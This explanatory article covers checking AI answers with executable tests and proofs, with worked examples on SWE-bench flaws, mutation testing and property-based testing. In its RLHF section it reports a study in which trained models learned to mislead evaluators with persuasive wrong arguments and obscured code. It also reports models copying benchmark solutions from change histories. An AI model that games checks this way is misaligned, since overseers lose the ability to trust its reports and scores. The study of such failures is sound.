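# Checking AI answers with executable tests and formal proofs instead of graders' judgment

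## Why correctness checks are moved from graders to machines

In machine checking, a computer accepts or rejects an AI system's answer by running it or verifying its proof, instead of relying on a grader, either a person or a second language model, to read and judge it. The check ignores any prose around the answer. For code, the computer runs the program on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. For mathematics, it checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. Developers use these checks to score models, choose among candidate answers and compute the reward in training.

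A small exercise shows the difference. HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems that OpenAI built for evaluating code-writing models, includes a request for a function that reports whether any two numbers in a list are closer to each other than a given threshold. Suppose a model returns this:

```python
def has_close_elements(numbers, threshold):
    for a in numbers:
        for b in numbers:
            if a != b and abs(a - b) < threshold:
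                return True
    return False
```

Suppose the AI adds an explanation to its code: "The function compares every pair of elements and returns True if any pair is closer than the threshold. The condition `a != b` stops it from comparing an element with itself." A reader who follows along will probably approve, because the code is short and matches the explanation, which already answers the one objection a careful reader might raise.

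Now run the function on the list `[1.0, 2.0, 2.0]` with a threshold of 0.5. The last two numbers are equal, so their distance is zero and the right result is `True`. The function returns `False`. Its condition compares values where it should compare positions, and so it skips equal numbers, which are the closest pair a list can contain. The explanation has no bearing on this result. (The faulty condition comes from a model-written test for this exercise that Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, discuss, a case that comes up again below.)

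The same exercise supplies an example for each of the basic terms.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The exact statement of what a correct answer must satisfy, in the form of tests, properties or a formal theorem | The function returns `True` exactly when two different positions in the list hold numbers closer together than the threshold. |
| Unit test | A small program that runs code on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one | Run the function on `[1.0, 2.0, 2.0]` with threshold 0.5 and expect `True`. |
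| Property-based test | A test that states a general rule and tries it on many automatically generated inputs | Generate a thousand random lists, append to each a copy of its first number, and expect `True` every time for any threshold above zero. |
| Proof assistant | Software, such as Lean, in which people or AI systems write theorems and proofs in a formal language and which checks them mechanically | A user states in Lean that the function meets the specification for every possible list, and Lean rejects the proof if any step fails to follow. |
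| False accept | A wrong answer that the check passes | A set of unit tests whose lists never repeat a number passes the faulty function. |
| False reject | A right answer that the check fails | A unit test that mistakenly expects `False` for `[1.0, 2.0, 2.0]` fails every correct function. |

Graders make false accepts and false rejects too. The reader who approved the function above made a false accept.

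### What sways a grader

A presentation effect is a change in a grader's verdict caused by how an answer is worded, formatted or argued, when its correctness has not changed. Code shows this most clearly because it is easy to change how a program looks without changing what it does. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) collected contest problems in five programming languages, 200 per language, each with one right and one wrong solution by a human programmer. They removed the comments and asked language models to judge each solution from the task description alone. Then they added the comment "correct code" to the top of each program. The share of wrong Python programs that GPT-4o rejected fell from 63.1% to 51.0%, and the share that Claude 3.5 Sonnet rejected fell from 80.7% to 65.3%. Python ignores comments when it runs a program, so the added comment could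 not have changed any test result.

Presentation can also lead a grader to reject a correct answer. When Moon and colleagues added comments that misdescribed the task to correct Python programs, the share GPT-4o accepted fell from 84.7% to 60.5%. Asking the judges to write test cases before scoring did not remove the biases.

Those judges date from 2024, and some of the weaknesses have since faded. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) reports bias tests run in October 2026 on judges that included GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. The 2026 models rarely changed their verdict when two answers swapped places, as older model judges often did. The tests also covered eight "typed decision models", which return a probability for each allowed verdict instead of writing text. They cost about one thirty-seventh as much but did worse. When the better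 of two answers was given an emotional tone, the accuracy of a typical one dropped from 99% to 42%, and the prompts that caused errors in these models tended to cause errors in the language models too. Both answers in the tone test reach the correct result, and the "better" one is only clearer and more coherent. The drop is therefore a failure to judge quality, and a machine check would not have helped because it would have accepted both answers.

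Other 2026 studies also found that model judges can be swayed by things unrelated to correctness. In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) varied only the prompt around the code. Their GPT-based judge picked the better of two candidate unit tests 77.46% of the time, but only 62.51% when the prompt contained a distraction. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), four of five model judges preferred the answer with markdown formatting (headings, bullet points, bold type) in 73% to 97% of pairs. Human annotators preferred it in 57% of the same pairs, which suggests that readability explains only a small part of the models' preference.

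People also make mistakes as graders, and explanations seem to sway them, though the evidence is limited. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) showed high-school graduates AI answers to hard entrance-exam problems that they could not solve themselves. Half of the answers were wrong. People who saw only the answer judged 57.3% of them correct, while those who also saw an argument for the answer judged 66.0% correct. The paper calls such explanations persuasive but not informative, which is a stronger claim than its figures support. Acceptance of right answers rose from 60.9% to 75.0%, while acceptance of wrong ones, calculated from the paper's accuracy figures, rose only from about 53% to about 58%. With 25 people per condition and four wrong answers each, the second increase is roughly five judgements and could easily be due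 to chance. The study does support the claim that people without a way to verify the answers did little better than guessing, with or without explanations.

### Training against human approval

When a model trains on graders' verdicts, predictable errors are a worse problem than random ones, because training will teach the model to exploit the pattern. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard training method for chat assistants, developers collect people's verdicts on a model's outputs, fit a reward model that imitates those verdicts, and then adjust the language model until its outputs score well. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) examines whether this training makes a model's answers correct more often or only makes them look correct.

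Wen and colleagues used two tasks. In question answering, the model read a long passage, chose one of two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes per item to decide which answer was correct. In programming, the model wrote programs for problems from APPS, a collection of exercises with an average of 34 unit tests each. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could write and run their own tests. The researchers counted a program as correct if it passed all the APPS tests, and compared the students' judgments with those results. For 250 questions per task, evaluators judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which model had produced them.

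For question answering, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, one that imitated human verdicts on that task and a general one fitted to the preferences of chatbot users. For programming, they had too few human verdicts to fit a reward model, so as a stand-in for human approval they rewarded a program for passing the two easiest APPS tests. They chose this stand-in because people in a pilot study had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests. It agreed with human verdicts (a correlation of 0.59) almost as well as humans agreed with each other (0.63).

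| Before → after training | Question answering, task-specific reward | Question answering, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |
| Evaluators' verdicts that were mistaken | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Rise in approval, in percentage points | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. The evaluators spent slightly more time on the trained model's programs (558 seconds versus 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they had not reduced their effort.

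The question-answering columns show an effect that is almost entirely due to presentation. Wen and colleagues computed false accepts only on items that both versions of the model got wrong. Each question had two options, so both versions had picked the same wrong answer and only the argument differed. After training, the arguments were less often self-contradictory, and evaluators found the invented evidence in them more convincing.

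In the programming experiment, by contrast, evaluators saw only code, with no explanation, and training changed the code itself. The trained model's wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow. This made them harder to read, so evaluators relied on a few tests, which the programs tended to pass. For one problem, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluators wrote but only 26.8% of the APPS tests. The earlier model's program passed 58.3% of the APPS tests, yet evaluators found its fault because the code was clearly laid out. Tangled code hides errors, which explains part of this result. The rest comes from weak testing, since the reward in this experiment was already a machine check but a very limited one. When Wen and colleagues used the full set of APPS tests as the reward, correctness went up and the trained model misled evaluators far less.

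How much of this carries over to ordinary training is disputed. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the study's code and concluded that major bugs may account for a significant portion of the findings, because they made the training setup unrealistic and very easy to game. When they corrected the problems for one of the experiments, they found no support for the original claims. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that standard RLHF teaches models to mislead, and the comparison with the full-test reward is also somewhat doubtful. The evaluators' results on the earlier model are more reliable because they don't depend on the disputed training. Experienced Python users accepted 29.6% of that model's wrong programs, even though they had ten minutes, were offered a bonus for accuracy and could run the code.

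### What the machine never sees

The central argument for machine checks takes one line. Let $t$ be the task, $c$ the content of the answer (the program, or the formal proof) and $p$ its presentation. A grader's verdict is a function of all three, while a machine check takes only two of them:

$$V_{\text{grader}} = g(t, c, p), \qquad V_{\text{machine}} = m(t, c).$$

Changing the presentation $p$ while holding $t$ and $c$ fixed cannot change $V_{\text{machine}}$, however persuasive the model becomes, because $p$ is not one of its inputs. A machine check therefore excludes presentation effects by construction, whereas better graders only reduce them, as the 2026 judges have done with answer order. Comments and variable names belong to $p$ even though they are in the program file, because editing comments or renaming variables consistently doesn't change the program's output.

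A check can be unaffected by style and still be wrong, as a check that accepted every program would be. A machine check's errors depend only on the task and the content of the answer, so they are repeatable. An engineer who finds a wrong answer that the check accepts can add a test to fix the error permanently, but a model in training that finds the error first can exploit it for reward every time.

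The errors occur when a check tests the wrong thing or too little of the right thing. The model-written test that Kaufman and colleagues discuss has both faults in a single line. The line is an assertion, a statement that halts the program if its condition is false. The condition is that either the function returned `False` or the list contains two unequal numbers closer together than the threshold.

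The assertion tests too little because its first alternative makes it hold whenever the function returns `False`. A function that always returns `False` therefore passes on every input, and so does the faulty function from the start of this section. The assertion also tests the wrong thing because it requires two different values, which repeats the confusion of values with positions. A correct function therefore fails when it returns `True` for `[2.0, 2.0]`.

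Somebody has to notice such mistakes, and programmers often miss them. Kaufman and colleagues showed 86 Python programmers short functions with model-written assertions and asked whether each assertion described its function correctly. The programmers judged 74% of the correct assertions accurately but only 49% of the incorrect ones, which is about chance, and they were about equally confident in both cases. Explanatory comments did not help overall. Programmers were less accurate with inaccurate comments than with accurate ones, and more confident with inaccurate comments than with none, so presentation can again influence judgments when people read the specification.

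Still, reviewing a specification is easier than grading answers. A grader has to judge each new answer alongside whatever its author has said in its favour. A specification is usually one short text that several people can examine before any answer exists, and it can then be used to check thousands of answers. This advantage shrinks if the model being tested also writes the specification and its explanatory comments. Any mistake in the specification that the reviewers miss also affects every later verdict.

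## Writing unit tests that decide whether a program is right

For most code, the specification is a set of unit tests (a test suite), and the verdict is only as reliable as the tests chosen. SWE-bench, a benchmark that grades AI systems on repairs to real software, follows the procedure below, with each step shown on a repair to one short function.

An online shop spreads its products over several pages. The function `page_count(items, per_page)` works out how many pages the shop needs. A customer reports that with 25 products, ten to a page, the last five never appear. The faulty code is one line long:

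```python
def page_count(items, per_page):
    return items // per_page
```

The operator `//` divides and rounds down, so 25 products get two pages instead of three. An AI system receives the report and the code and has to produce a patch, a code change that fixes the fault.

### From the interface to the verdict

The test writer first defines the interface, which is everything about the function that the tests rely on. In this example, it consists of the function's name, the order of its two arguments, their range (whole numbers, with at least one product per page) and a whole number as the result. The task text has to state all of this, because a program that solves the problem but gives the function another name fails every test that calls the expected one.

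Next comes a reference solution:

```python
def page_count(items, per_page):
    return (items + per_page - 1) // per_page
```

Adding `per_page - 1` before dividing rounds an incomplete page up and leaves exact multiples alone. The reference solution shows that the task is solvable and helps find mistakes in the tests, since if it fails a test, one of the two is wrong. But it is a poor source of expected results, because the tests would then require any mistakes it makes. In the flipt project, the developers had implemented the operator "is not one of" exactly like "is one of", and their tests required the mistake. They later fixed it, but SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench, already included the old tests. A correct program therefore fails them, according to *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

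The test writer then chooses inputs, including ordinary cases that represent typical use and boundary cases where the right behaviour changes. For `page_count`, the boundary cases include an empty shop and exact multiples of the page size, since 20 products fill two pages and 21 need a third.

Checking a repair requires two groups of tests. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass on the repaired code, which shows that the patch had some effect on the reported fault. Pass-to-pass tests pass on the old code and must still pass on the repaired code, to check that the patch broke nothing else. Running each test on the old code and on the reference solution shows which group it belongs to. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) points out that a fail-to-pass result is modest evidence, because the test separates two versions of the program but may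 cover just one example of what the repair should achieve.

Suppose the test writer settles on three tests: the reported case, a shop whose products fit on one page, and a long list that runs over by a single product. All three fail on the old code and pass on the reference solution. Now an AI system submits this patch:

```python
def page_count(items, per_page):
    return items // per_page + 1
```

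| Test | Old code | Reference solution | Submitted patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| `page_count(25, 10) == 3` | 2, fails | 3, passes | 3, passes |
| `page_count(7, 10) == 1` | 0, fails | 1, passes | 1, passes |
| `page_count(101, 10) == 11` | 10, fails | 11, passes | 11, passes |
| Added: `page_count(20, 10) == 2` | 2, passes | 2, passes | 3, fails |

The patch passes the three original tests and fixes the fault the customer reported. But it adds a page even when the products fill their pages exactly, so a shop with 20 products gets an empty third page. The fourth test catches this. It is a pass-to-pass test because the old code already handled 20 products correctly.

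All the runs take place in an isolated environment, usually a container, which packages the program with fixed versions of everything it depends on. For Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, engineers built these environments by hand and checked the tests for flakiness, the tendency of a test to pass on one run and fail on the next with the same code. Isolation must also keep the program from reaching the answer or the testing software. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding that models copied solutions from the projects' change histories. Wu and colleagues describe an older case in which repair software that didn't use AI patched the interpreter for the PHP language, and the patched interpreter was then used to help decide whether it passed its own tests.

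Finally, the test writer sets the rule for the verdict. With $F$ for the fail-to-pass tests, $P$ for the pass-to-pass tests and $c$ for the patch, the rule in SWE-bench is

$$V(c) = \text{accept} \iff \text{the program with } c \text{ applied passes every test in } F \cup P.$$

A patch gets no partial credit. The AI system has no access to the tests, because it could otherwise fit its patch to them. This danger grows when test results are used as a training signal. Passing the tests doesn't show whether a project's maintainers would want the patch, which METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has studied.

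### Planting faults to measure a suite

A test writer who stopped at three tests would have had little reason to suspect a gap. The usual measure of thoroughness is coverage, the share of a program's lines that the tests execute. `page_count` has a single line of working code, so any one test gives it full coverage. Coverage is a weak guide in larger programs too. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) cites a study by Inozemtseva and Holmes in which coverage did not correlate strongly with a suite's effectiveness once they controlled for the number of tests.

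Mutation testing measures fault detection directly. The tester plants a small fault in the reference solution and runs the suite. The faulty version is a mutant, and the suite kills it if at least one test fails. The mutation score is the share of mutants that the suite kills, leaving out equivalent mutants, whose changed code behaves exactly like the original:

$$\text{mutation score} = \frac{\text{mutants killed}}{\text{all mutants} - \text{equivalent mutants}}$$

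Here are six mutants of the reference solution for `page_count`, with ten products to a page throughout.

| Mutant | Numbers of products for which the test fails |
|---|---|
| `(items - per_page - 1) // per_page` | 25, 7, 101, 20 |
| `(items + per_page - 1) / per_page` | 25, 7, 20 |
| `(items + per_page - 2) // per_page` | 101 |
| `(items + per_page) // per_page` | 20 |
| `(items + per_page + 1) // per_page` | 20 |
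| `(items - 1) // per_page + 1` | none (equivalent) |

The last mutant gives the same result as the reference solution for every permitted input, so only the other five count toward the score. The original three tests kill three of them, a score of 60%. Both survivors make the same mistake as the submitted patch, and a test writer who looked into why they survived would think to add the test with 20 products, which raises the score to 100%. The test with 101 products is also worth having, since no other test in the table kills the third mutant.

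Equivalent mutants are easy to identify here, but no algorithm can identify them for every program. *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (2026) therefore leaves them in the count, which can only lower the score, on the grounds that they are rare in practice.

A test suite with a perfect score can still be incomplete. The expression `round(items / per_page + 0.5)` passes all four tests but gives four pages instead of three for 30 products at 10 per page. Python rounds a number halfway between two integers to the even one, so 2.5 becomes 2 but 3.5 becomes 4. None of the six mutants had a similar fault, so the score didn't reveal this gap in the tests.

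The choice of mutants therefore matters. Traditional tools make them by fixed rules, such as replacing a plus with a minus. In *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing*, Kiele, Saad and Wang (2026) instead gave a language model the existing tests and asked for a faulty program that passes them, so that every success exposes a gap in the suite. They confirmed the faults with the larger test suites of EvalPlus, a project that extends existing benchmarks. *Who Verifies the Builder?* cites evidence that killing mutants correlates with finding real faults. This correlation is less settled for suites written by language models, because few studies have directly measured how many real bugs those suites find (*Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate*, 2026).

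### Wrong patches that SWE-bench accepts

SWE-bench contains 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task pairs a problem report with the pull request that resolved it, meaning the changes that the project's developers submitted for review. The pull request provides both the tests and the developers' patch, which is the reference solution. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), three experts reviewed each of 1,699 tasks in 2024, and OpenAI kept 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified. Most of the studies below use that set.

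The developers wrote these tests to check their own repair, and had no reason to anticipate the many others that AI systems would later propose. SWE-bench also runs only the test files that the pull request changed. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) ran all of each project's existing test files on 877 patches from three AI coding tools, all of which had passed SWE-bench's tests. Of these, 68 (7.8%) failed, which lowered the tools' scores by 4.5 percentage points on average.

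To find errors that the developers' tests miss, researchers had a language model write tests on which a tool's patch and the developers' patch give different results. They ran each test 20 times on both versions to remove flaky ones. On the remaining tests, 260 of the tools' patches (29.6%) gave different results from the developers' patches, and 215 of these had also passed the projects' full test suites.

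One example comes from SymPy, a Python library for algebra. Creating the point (1, 2) with automatic evaluation off caused a crash with the message "Imaginary coordinates are not permitted", although neither coordinate is imaginary. One tool's patch skipped the check for imaginary coordinates whenever evaluation was off. This stopped the crash and passed the benchmark's tests, but the library then accepted points that did have imaginary coordinates. The new test tries to create such a point and passes only if the library raises the error.

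A patch that behaves differently can still be right. Wang and colleagues examined 77 of the 260 patches by hand and judged 22 wrong and four right. They could not decide about the other 51, because the problem reports contained nothing about the behaviour in question. If the sample is representative and only those 22 are wrong, about 11% of all 877 passing patches are wrong and the tools' scores are about six points too high. If the 51 undecided patches are also wrong, the share of wrong patches rises to about 31%.

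Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *UTBoost*, also had a language model write extra tests, and reviewed by hand the cases where a submitted patch and the developers' patch gave different results. They found 36 tasks with insufficient tests across SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task selection that partly overlaps with Verified. In one task, a curve-fitting function had to handle missing data. The original test removed the x and y values from the same rows, so it passed a patch that dropped missing values from each column separately and raised an error if the columns then differed in length. The patch failed when a test removed an x value but kept its y value.

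The same study found 345 wrong patches that the benchmark had labelled as passed, 176 in Lite and 169 in Verified. The new tests catch 262 of them. The other 83 came to light only when Yu and colleagues corrected the program that SWE-bench uses to read results from the text a test run prints. That program sometimes mistook a line of description for the name of a test, so a verdict could be wrong even when the tests were right.

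The number of wrong patches a study finds depends heavily on how thorough its tests are. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) strengthened the tests for SWE-bench Verified through mutation testing, in which a language model wrote faulty patches that passed the existing tests and then wrote new tests to catch them. The strengthened tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 passing patches from the 30 leading AI systems (19.8%), whereas the *UTBoost* tests rejected 105 of the same patches. The top system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and the system dropped to fifth place. In one task, 25 patches did not convert a database password to text, but they passed the original test because it used only a password that was already text.

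*SWE-Proof* (2026) reports a still higher rate. Its new tests rejected 26.8% of the patches that had passed every test in SWE-bench Verified. A test counted if the developers' patch passed it and the AI system's patch failed, so the figure measures how many patches behave differently from the developers' patch. Given how many such differences Wang and colleagues could not classify, it is safer to read 26.8% as the share of suspicious patches than as the share of wrong ones.

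### Right patches that SWE-bench rejects

OpenAI looked for the opposite error in its February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified. The audit covered 138 of the 500 tasks, and at least six experienced software engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in the tests or task text of 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%).

In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details of the developers' implementation. One example is an interface mistake in a task about a tool that draws diagrams of Python programs. The tool ignored type hints, the notes in code that state what kind of value a variable holds. The developers' repair added a function called `get_annotation`, and the tests import it by name. That name appears nowhere in the problem report, so a patch that makes the tool read type hints in some other way fails before any test runs.

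In another 18.8%, the tests covered behaviour that the task text left out. For example, a SymPy pull request fixed three separate problems with one function, and the tests check all three, but the task text describes only one. OpenAI found that models often fixed the described problem correctly and failed on the other two. The remaining 5.1% had miscellaneous flaws.

The figure of 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI audited the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently over 64 attempts. Models fail a task when its tests reject right patches, so this sample was bound to contain more such tasks than a random one would. If the 362 unaudited tasks were all sound, the rate for the full benchmark would be 82 in 500, or 16.4%. The audit sets no upper limit, and Wu and colleagues likewise conclude that an estimate for the whole benchmark would need a representative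 sample. Choosing tasks by failure also makes lenient tests hard to find, since those help models succeed.

Flawed tests can favour a model that has memorised the developers' solution over one that solves the problem as stated. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a parameter named `edit_only`, which the task text doesn't specify. The model's written reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from the release notes of Django, the software being patched.

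OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement and then audited it too, starting with all 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 as possibly broken. Of those, AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 broken (27.4% of the benchmark). In a separate review of the same 286, software engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* puts the share at about 30% and withdraws the company's recommendation. Unlike the 59.4%, this estimate covers the whole benchmark.

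The share of tasks judged broken also includes those with tests so weak that incomplete repairs pass, so it is not a rate of false rejects. The engineers named this as the main flaw in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks and the AI agents in 4.1%. Without those tasks, the two reviews nearly agree, at 24.7% and 23.3%. Some broken tasks can still be passed. The best models had passed 80.3% of the 731 tasks and failed about 144, so they passed at least 56 of the 200 tasks judged broken under the stricter count.

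Lenient tests may be more common than OpenAI's figures suggest. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reports an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks, done with the model Claude, in which leniency was the most common fault. In one task, users should be able to register with an invitation and no email address, but both tests supply an address. One person's audit with a language model is weaker evidence than a review by a panel of engineers. But its sample was random, while OpenAI's filter relied partly on records of failed attempts, which seem more likely to reveal strict tests than lenient ones.

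### Why reducing one error can increase the other

Let $A(T)$ be the set of programs that pass every test in the suite $T$, and let $R$ be the set of right programs. The false accepts are the programs in $A(T)$ but not in $R$, and the false rejects are those in $R$ but not in $A(T)$. Now add further tests $T'$. A program that passes the larger suite has also passed the smaller one, so

$$A(T \cup T') \subseteq A(T).$$

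For a fixed collection of programs, adding tests can never increase false accepts or reduce false rejects. Deleting tests can only have the opposite effects. A new test adds no false rejects only if every right program passes it.

The test with 20 products meets that condition. The test `page_count(0, 10) == 0` is a less certain case. A test writer might add it because the reference solution returns 0, but a developer may have chosen to return 1 so that an empty shop still shows one page, with a note that nothing is for sale. The customer's report contains nothing about empty shops. The old code did return 0, but perhaps nobody intended that. If 1 is acceptable, the new test causes a false reject, and if another part of the shop's software depends on 0, leaving the test out causes a false accept. More tests can't settle this, because somebody has to decide what the function should do. The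 51 patches that Wang and colleagues could not classify raise the same problem.

*SWE-ABS* strengthened the test suites for 500 tasks using a language model that could see the developers' patch for each task. A manual inspection found that in 53 tasks the new tests required some peculiarity of that patch, which a correct patch could lack. The researchers revised or removed those tests before counting rejections, but 501 of the 2,184 rejected patches belong to these 53 tasks, so almost a quarter of the headline result depends on the revisions being right. The paper calls 53 in 500 a false-negative rate of 10.6%. Wu and colleagues object that this is the share of tasks that had faulty new tests, not the share of correct patches that the suites reject.

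Benchmark designers have two ways to cut false rejects without letting wrong patches back in. They can rewrite the test to accept every permitted behaviour, or they can state the hidden requirement in the task text, as SWE-bench Pro does with a list of requirements for each task. Stating the requirement makes the verdict fairer but changes what the benchmark measures, because working out the requirements is part of a programmer's job.

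The test writer should try the suite on right programs that differ from the reference solution as well as on wrong ones. Suites written by language models do badly on this check. In SWEPatchTest, a benchmark that Wu and colleagues describe, the best configuration produced suites that failed on the old code and passed on the developers' patch in 59.29% of 619 tasks. In only 9.21% did the suite also accept all the sampled right patches and reject all the wrong ones. This second criterion is strict, because one mistaken verdict fails the whole task. The labels "right" and "wrong" also come from the original benchmarks' tests, which contain errors.

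Scores from imperfect test suites will stay in use, so Ganhotra (2026) argues in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that anyone who publishes a ranking should also publish an audit of its tests. He asks them to disclose the hidden requirements that the tests assume and, where a cleaner subset of the tasks exists, to report a second score on that subset.

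## Testing general rules on many generated inputs

The three original tests for `page_count` didn't cover exactly 20 products because nobody had thought to try it. Property-based testing reduces that risk by having a program generate the inputs and check a general rule on all of them. *QuickCheck* (Claessen and Hughes, 2000) combined two older ideas, random testing and machine-checkable specifications, in a tool of about 300 lines for the programming language Haskell. Many other languages now have similar tools, and most of the research below uses Hypothesis, a Python library.

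### From a rule to the smallest failing input

One HumanEval problem asks for a function that returns the elements two lists share, sorted and without repeats. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, discuss an answer from ChatGPT that comes down to this:

```python
def common(l1, l2):
    shared = sorted(set(l1) & set(l2))
    return list(set(shared))
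```

The function sorts the shared elements and then converts them to a set, which does not preserve their order. A generated test case reveals this mistake, which the benchmark's hand-picked cases miss.

| Origin of the input | Lists | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-picked | `[4, 3, 2, 8]` and `[]` | `[]` | right |
| Hand-picked | `[5, 3, 2, 8]` and `[3, 2]` | `[2, 3]` | right |
| Hand-picked | `[4, 3, 2, 8]` and `[3, 2, 4]` | `[2, 3, 4]` | right |
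| Generated | `[6, 8, 1]` and `[6, 8, 1]` | `[8, 1, 6]` | wrong |

The standard version of Python stores the numbers in a very small set in eight slots. Each number's slot depends on its remainder after division by eight, and Python lists the numbers in slot order. Shared numbers below eight therefore happen to come out sorted, but 8 has remainder zero, so it comes before 1 and 6.

A property-based test for this function begins with a rule. The result must be sorted and free of repeats, so each number in it must be smaller than the next. Nobody has to work out an expected result to check this rule, so it applies to lists that nobody has looked at.

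The tester then writes a generator, the code that produces the inputs. The generator below makes lists of whole numbers from 0 to 999. The test passes the same list to the function twice, because two unrelated lists would rarely have any numbers in common.

```python
from hypothesis import given, strategies as st

@given(st.lists(st.integers(0, 999)))
def test_ascending(numbers):
    result = common(numbers, numbers)
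    for left, right in zip(result, result[1:]):
        assert left < right
```

Hypothesis runs the test on up to 100 lists unless the tester sets another number. Suppose one of them is `[6, 8, 1]`. The function returns `[8, 1, 6]`, and the assertion fails because 8 is not smaller than 1.

Finally, the tool shrinks the failing input. It deletes an element or lowers a number, reruns the test, and keeps the change only if the test still fails. When the tool deletes the 6, the remaining list `[8, 1]` still fails. Deleting or lowering either number makes the test pass, so the tool undoes those changes and reports `[8, 1]`. Shrinking matters more when the first failing input has hundreds of elements. Claessen and Hughes credit shrinking to Andy Gill, an early QuickCheck user who had found it hard to trace large counterexamples back to a fault.

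The rule in this test covers only the order of the result, so a function that always returned an empty list would pass. The tester needs to add a rule that the result contains exactly the numbers found in both lists, and to use a generator that also produces pairs of different lists.

### Four kinds of rule

Most rules belong to one of four kinds, and a wrong program can satisfy any of them.

| Kind of rule | Example | A wrong program that obeys it |
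|---|---|---|
| Round trip: undoing an operation restores the original | Decoding an encoded text gives back the text. | An encoder and a decoder that both leave the text unchanged |
| Invariant: every result has a certain feature | A sorted list is in ascending order. | A sorting function that drops some elements |
| Relation between two runs | Sorting a list and sorting its reverse give the same result. | A function that always returns an empty list |
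| Agreement with a reference implementation | A fast sorting function gives the same results as a slow, simple one. | A function with the same mistake as the reference |

Even simple rules can expose faults in widely used software. In *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) had an AI agent write properties for 100 Python packages. In an Amazon cloud library, a round-trip rule failed on a function that splits a dictionary into chunks. Joining the chunks should restore the dictionary, but the function kept returning the first chunk. In NumPy, Python's main numerical library, an invariant failed because a random-number function sometimes returned negative numbers, which it should never do.

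A reference implementation can come from a different program. Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, ran a similar agent on ten programs, including databases and compilers. One of its tests compared text replacement in the database ArangoDB with Python's own replacement function. When the text was empty, ArangoDB returned a null value instead of empty text. Its developers merged a fix the day after confirming the fault.

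Checking how two runs relate is useful when the right output is hard to determine. For example, according to the manual for cronie, a program that runs jobs on a schedule, `@weekly` means the same as `0 0 * * 0`. A test can therefore check that the two schedules match without working out any dates.

Naziri and colleagues estimate that, in a sample of 500 of the agent's tests, 47.5% mainly checked an invariant, 21.3% a relation between runs, 19.3% agreement with another implementation and 3.5% a round trip. Language models assigned these labels. Two models from different companies agreed on the kind of test in 82% of the cases that both labelled.

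### How many inputs are enough

Let $p$ be the fraction of generated inputs on which a fault shows. A single input misses the fault with probability $1-p$, so $n$ independent inputs all miss it with probability

$$P(\text{miss}) = (1-p)^n.$$

For a fault that shows on 1% of inputs, 100 inputs all miss it with probability $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$. To detect it with 95% confidence, the tester needs $0.99^n \le 0.05$, so

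$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} \approx 298.1,$$

which means 299 inputs.

| Share of inputs that show the fault | Chance that 100 inputs all miss it | Inputs needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.003% | 29 |
| 1% | 37% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 99% | 29,956 |

For rare faults, the required number of inputs is close to $3/p$. The documentation for Hypothesis describes its default of 100 inputs as a compromise between running time and the chance of missing a fault. It recommends tens of thousands of inputs for one-off tests, and reports new faults in the algebra library SymPy that appeared only after several million inputs.

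The fraction $p$ depends on both the program and the generator. If 299 inputs pass, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the generator's inputs would fail. This result gives no information about inputs the generator never produces, and only a proof covers every possible input.

### Inputs that chance rarely produces

Suppose the test for `common` had used two separate lists, each with three different numbers drawn at random from 0 to 999. The fault can show only if the lists share at least two numbers, which happens in about one pair in 55,000. A run of 100 pairs would miss it more than 99.8% of the time, and a 95% chance of finding it would take over 160,000 pairs. If the generator instead draws one list of two different numbers and the test passes it as both arguments, the fault shows on more than 40% of inputs, and a run of ten inputs misses it less than 1% of the time.

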